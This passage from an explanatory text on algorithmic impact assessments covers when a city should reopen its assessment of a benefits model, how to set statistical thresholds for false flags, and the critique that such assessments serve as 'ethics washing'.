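- **A change in the work around it.** Suppose investigators need three weeks to check a missing paper instead of two. Applicants then need their letter within 7 days instead of 14 if the city is to pay them within the legal limit.
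- **A change in the law** or a relevant court ruling.
- **An unexpected result.** An indicator crosses its threshold, or someone suffers a harm that isn't on the form.
- **The review date.** This catches slow changes that nobody noticed.

The third of these is the easiest to miss because the software stays the same. Somebody has to own the document and be responsible for noticing such changes. Straatman and colleagues found that some organisations had not thought about the purpose of their assessment beforehand, which left it unclear who owned the document and who would keep it up to date.

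Thresholds also need to allow for chance. In group B, the model wrongly flags 180 people a year, or 15 a month on average. If these cases occur independently at a steady rate, there is about a 3 percent chance of 23 or more in any given month. A city that reopened its assessment after every such month would do so needlessly in about one year out of three. With a threshold of 26, that would happen in about 7 percent of years, but the city would be slower to notice a real deterioration. The city could use the lower threshold to prompt a quick look at the files and the higher one to reopen the assessment.

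### Assessments as cover

Critics of impact assessments often call them ethics washing, meaning that organisations use them to look responsible while doing what they had already decided. On this view, an assessment does harm by making a bad decision harder to oppose. A councillor who might have voted against the benefits model sees 40 pages of analysis and assumes that somebody has dealt with the problem.

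One supplier of hiring software wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but as far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of the audit didn't even include the number of applicants in each group. Timing can also reveal a poor assessment. If a city signs a five-year contract in March and finishes its assessment in June, the assessment probably didn't inform the decision to buy.

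A specific assessment gives opponents of a deployment evidence they can use. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of the New York audits only because employers had to publish them. Amsterdam ended its welfare project after its own measurements showed that the model was biased. Without assessments, organisations would still deploy the same systems, but outsiders would have less evidence against them.

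This reply doesn't apply to the flawed passage above, which contains nothing anyone could use against the city. The critics are right about an assessment like that, and the council should send it back instead of accepting it with comments. The reply also holds only if someone who reads the assessment has the power to stop the system. If nobody does, even an honest assessment may only record the harm.

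Straatman and colleagues suggest a rule that would make it harder to use an assessment to justify a deployment. If an assessment finds that an algorithm affects human rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to change or stop it. But a favourable assessment doesn't automatically mean that the organisation should go ahead. The officials who want the benefits model would still have to persuade the council that it is worth having, and they couldn't do that by saying it passed the assessment.

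The charge is also easier to test across many assessments than in a single one. Suppose the city has completed 20 and none has changed or stopped a system. If one system in five had needed a change, and the assessments were good at finding such problems, this would happen only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). The city might have unusually good systems, but it is more likely that its assessments don't affect its decisions. The council can check by asking for a list of past assessments with the date of each, the date of the contract, and what changed in between.
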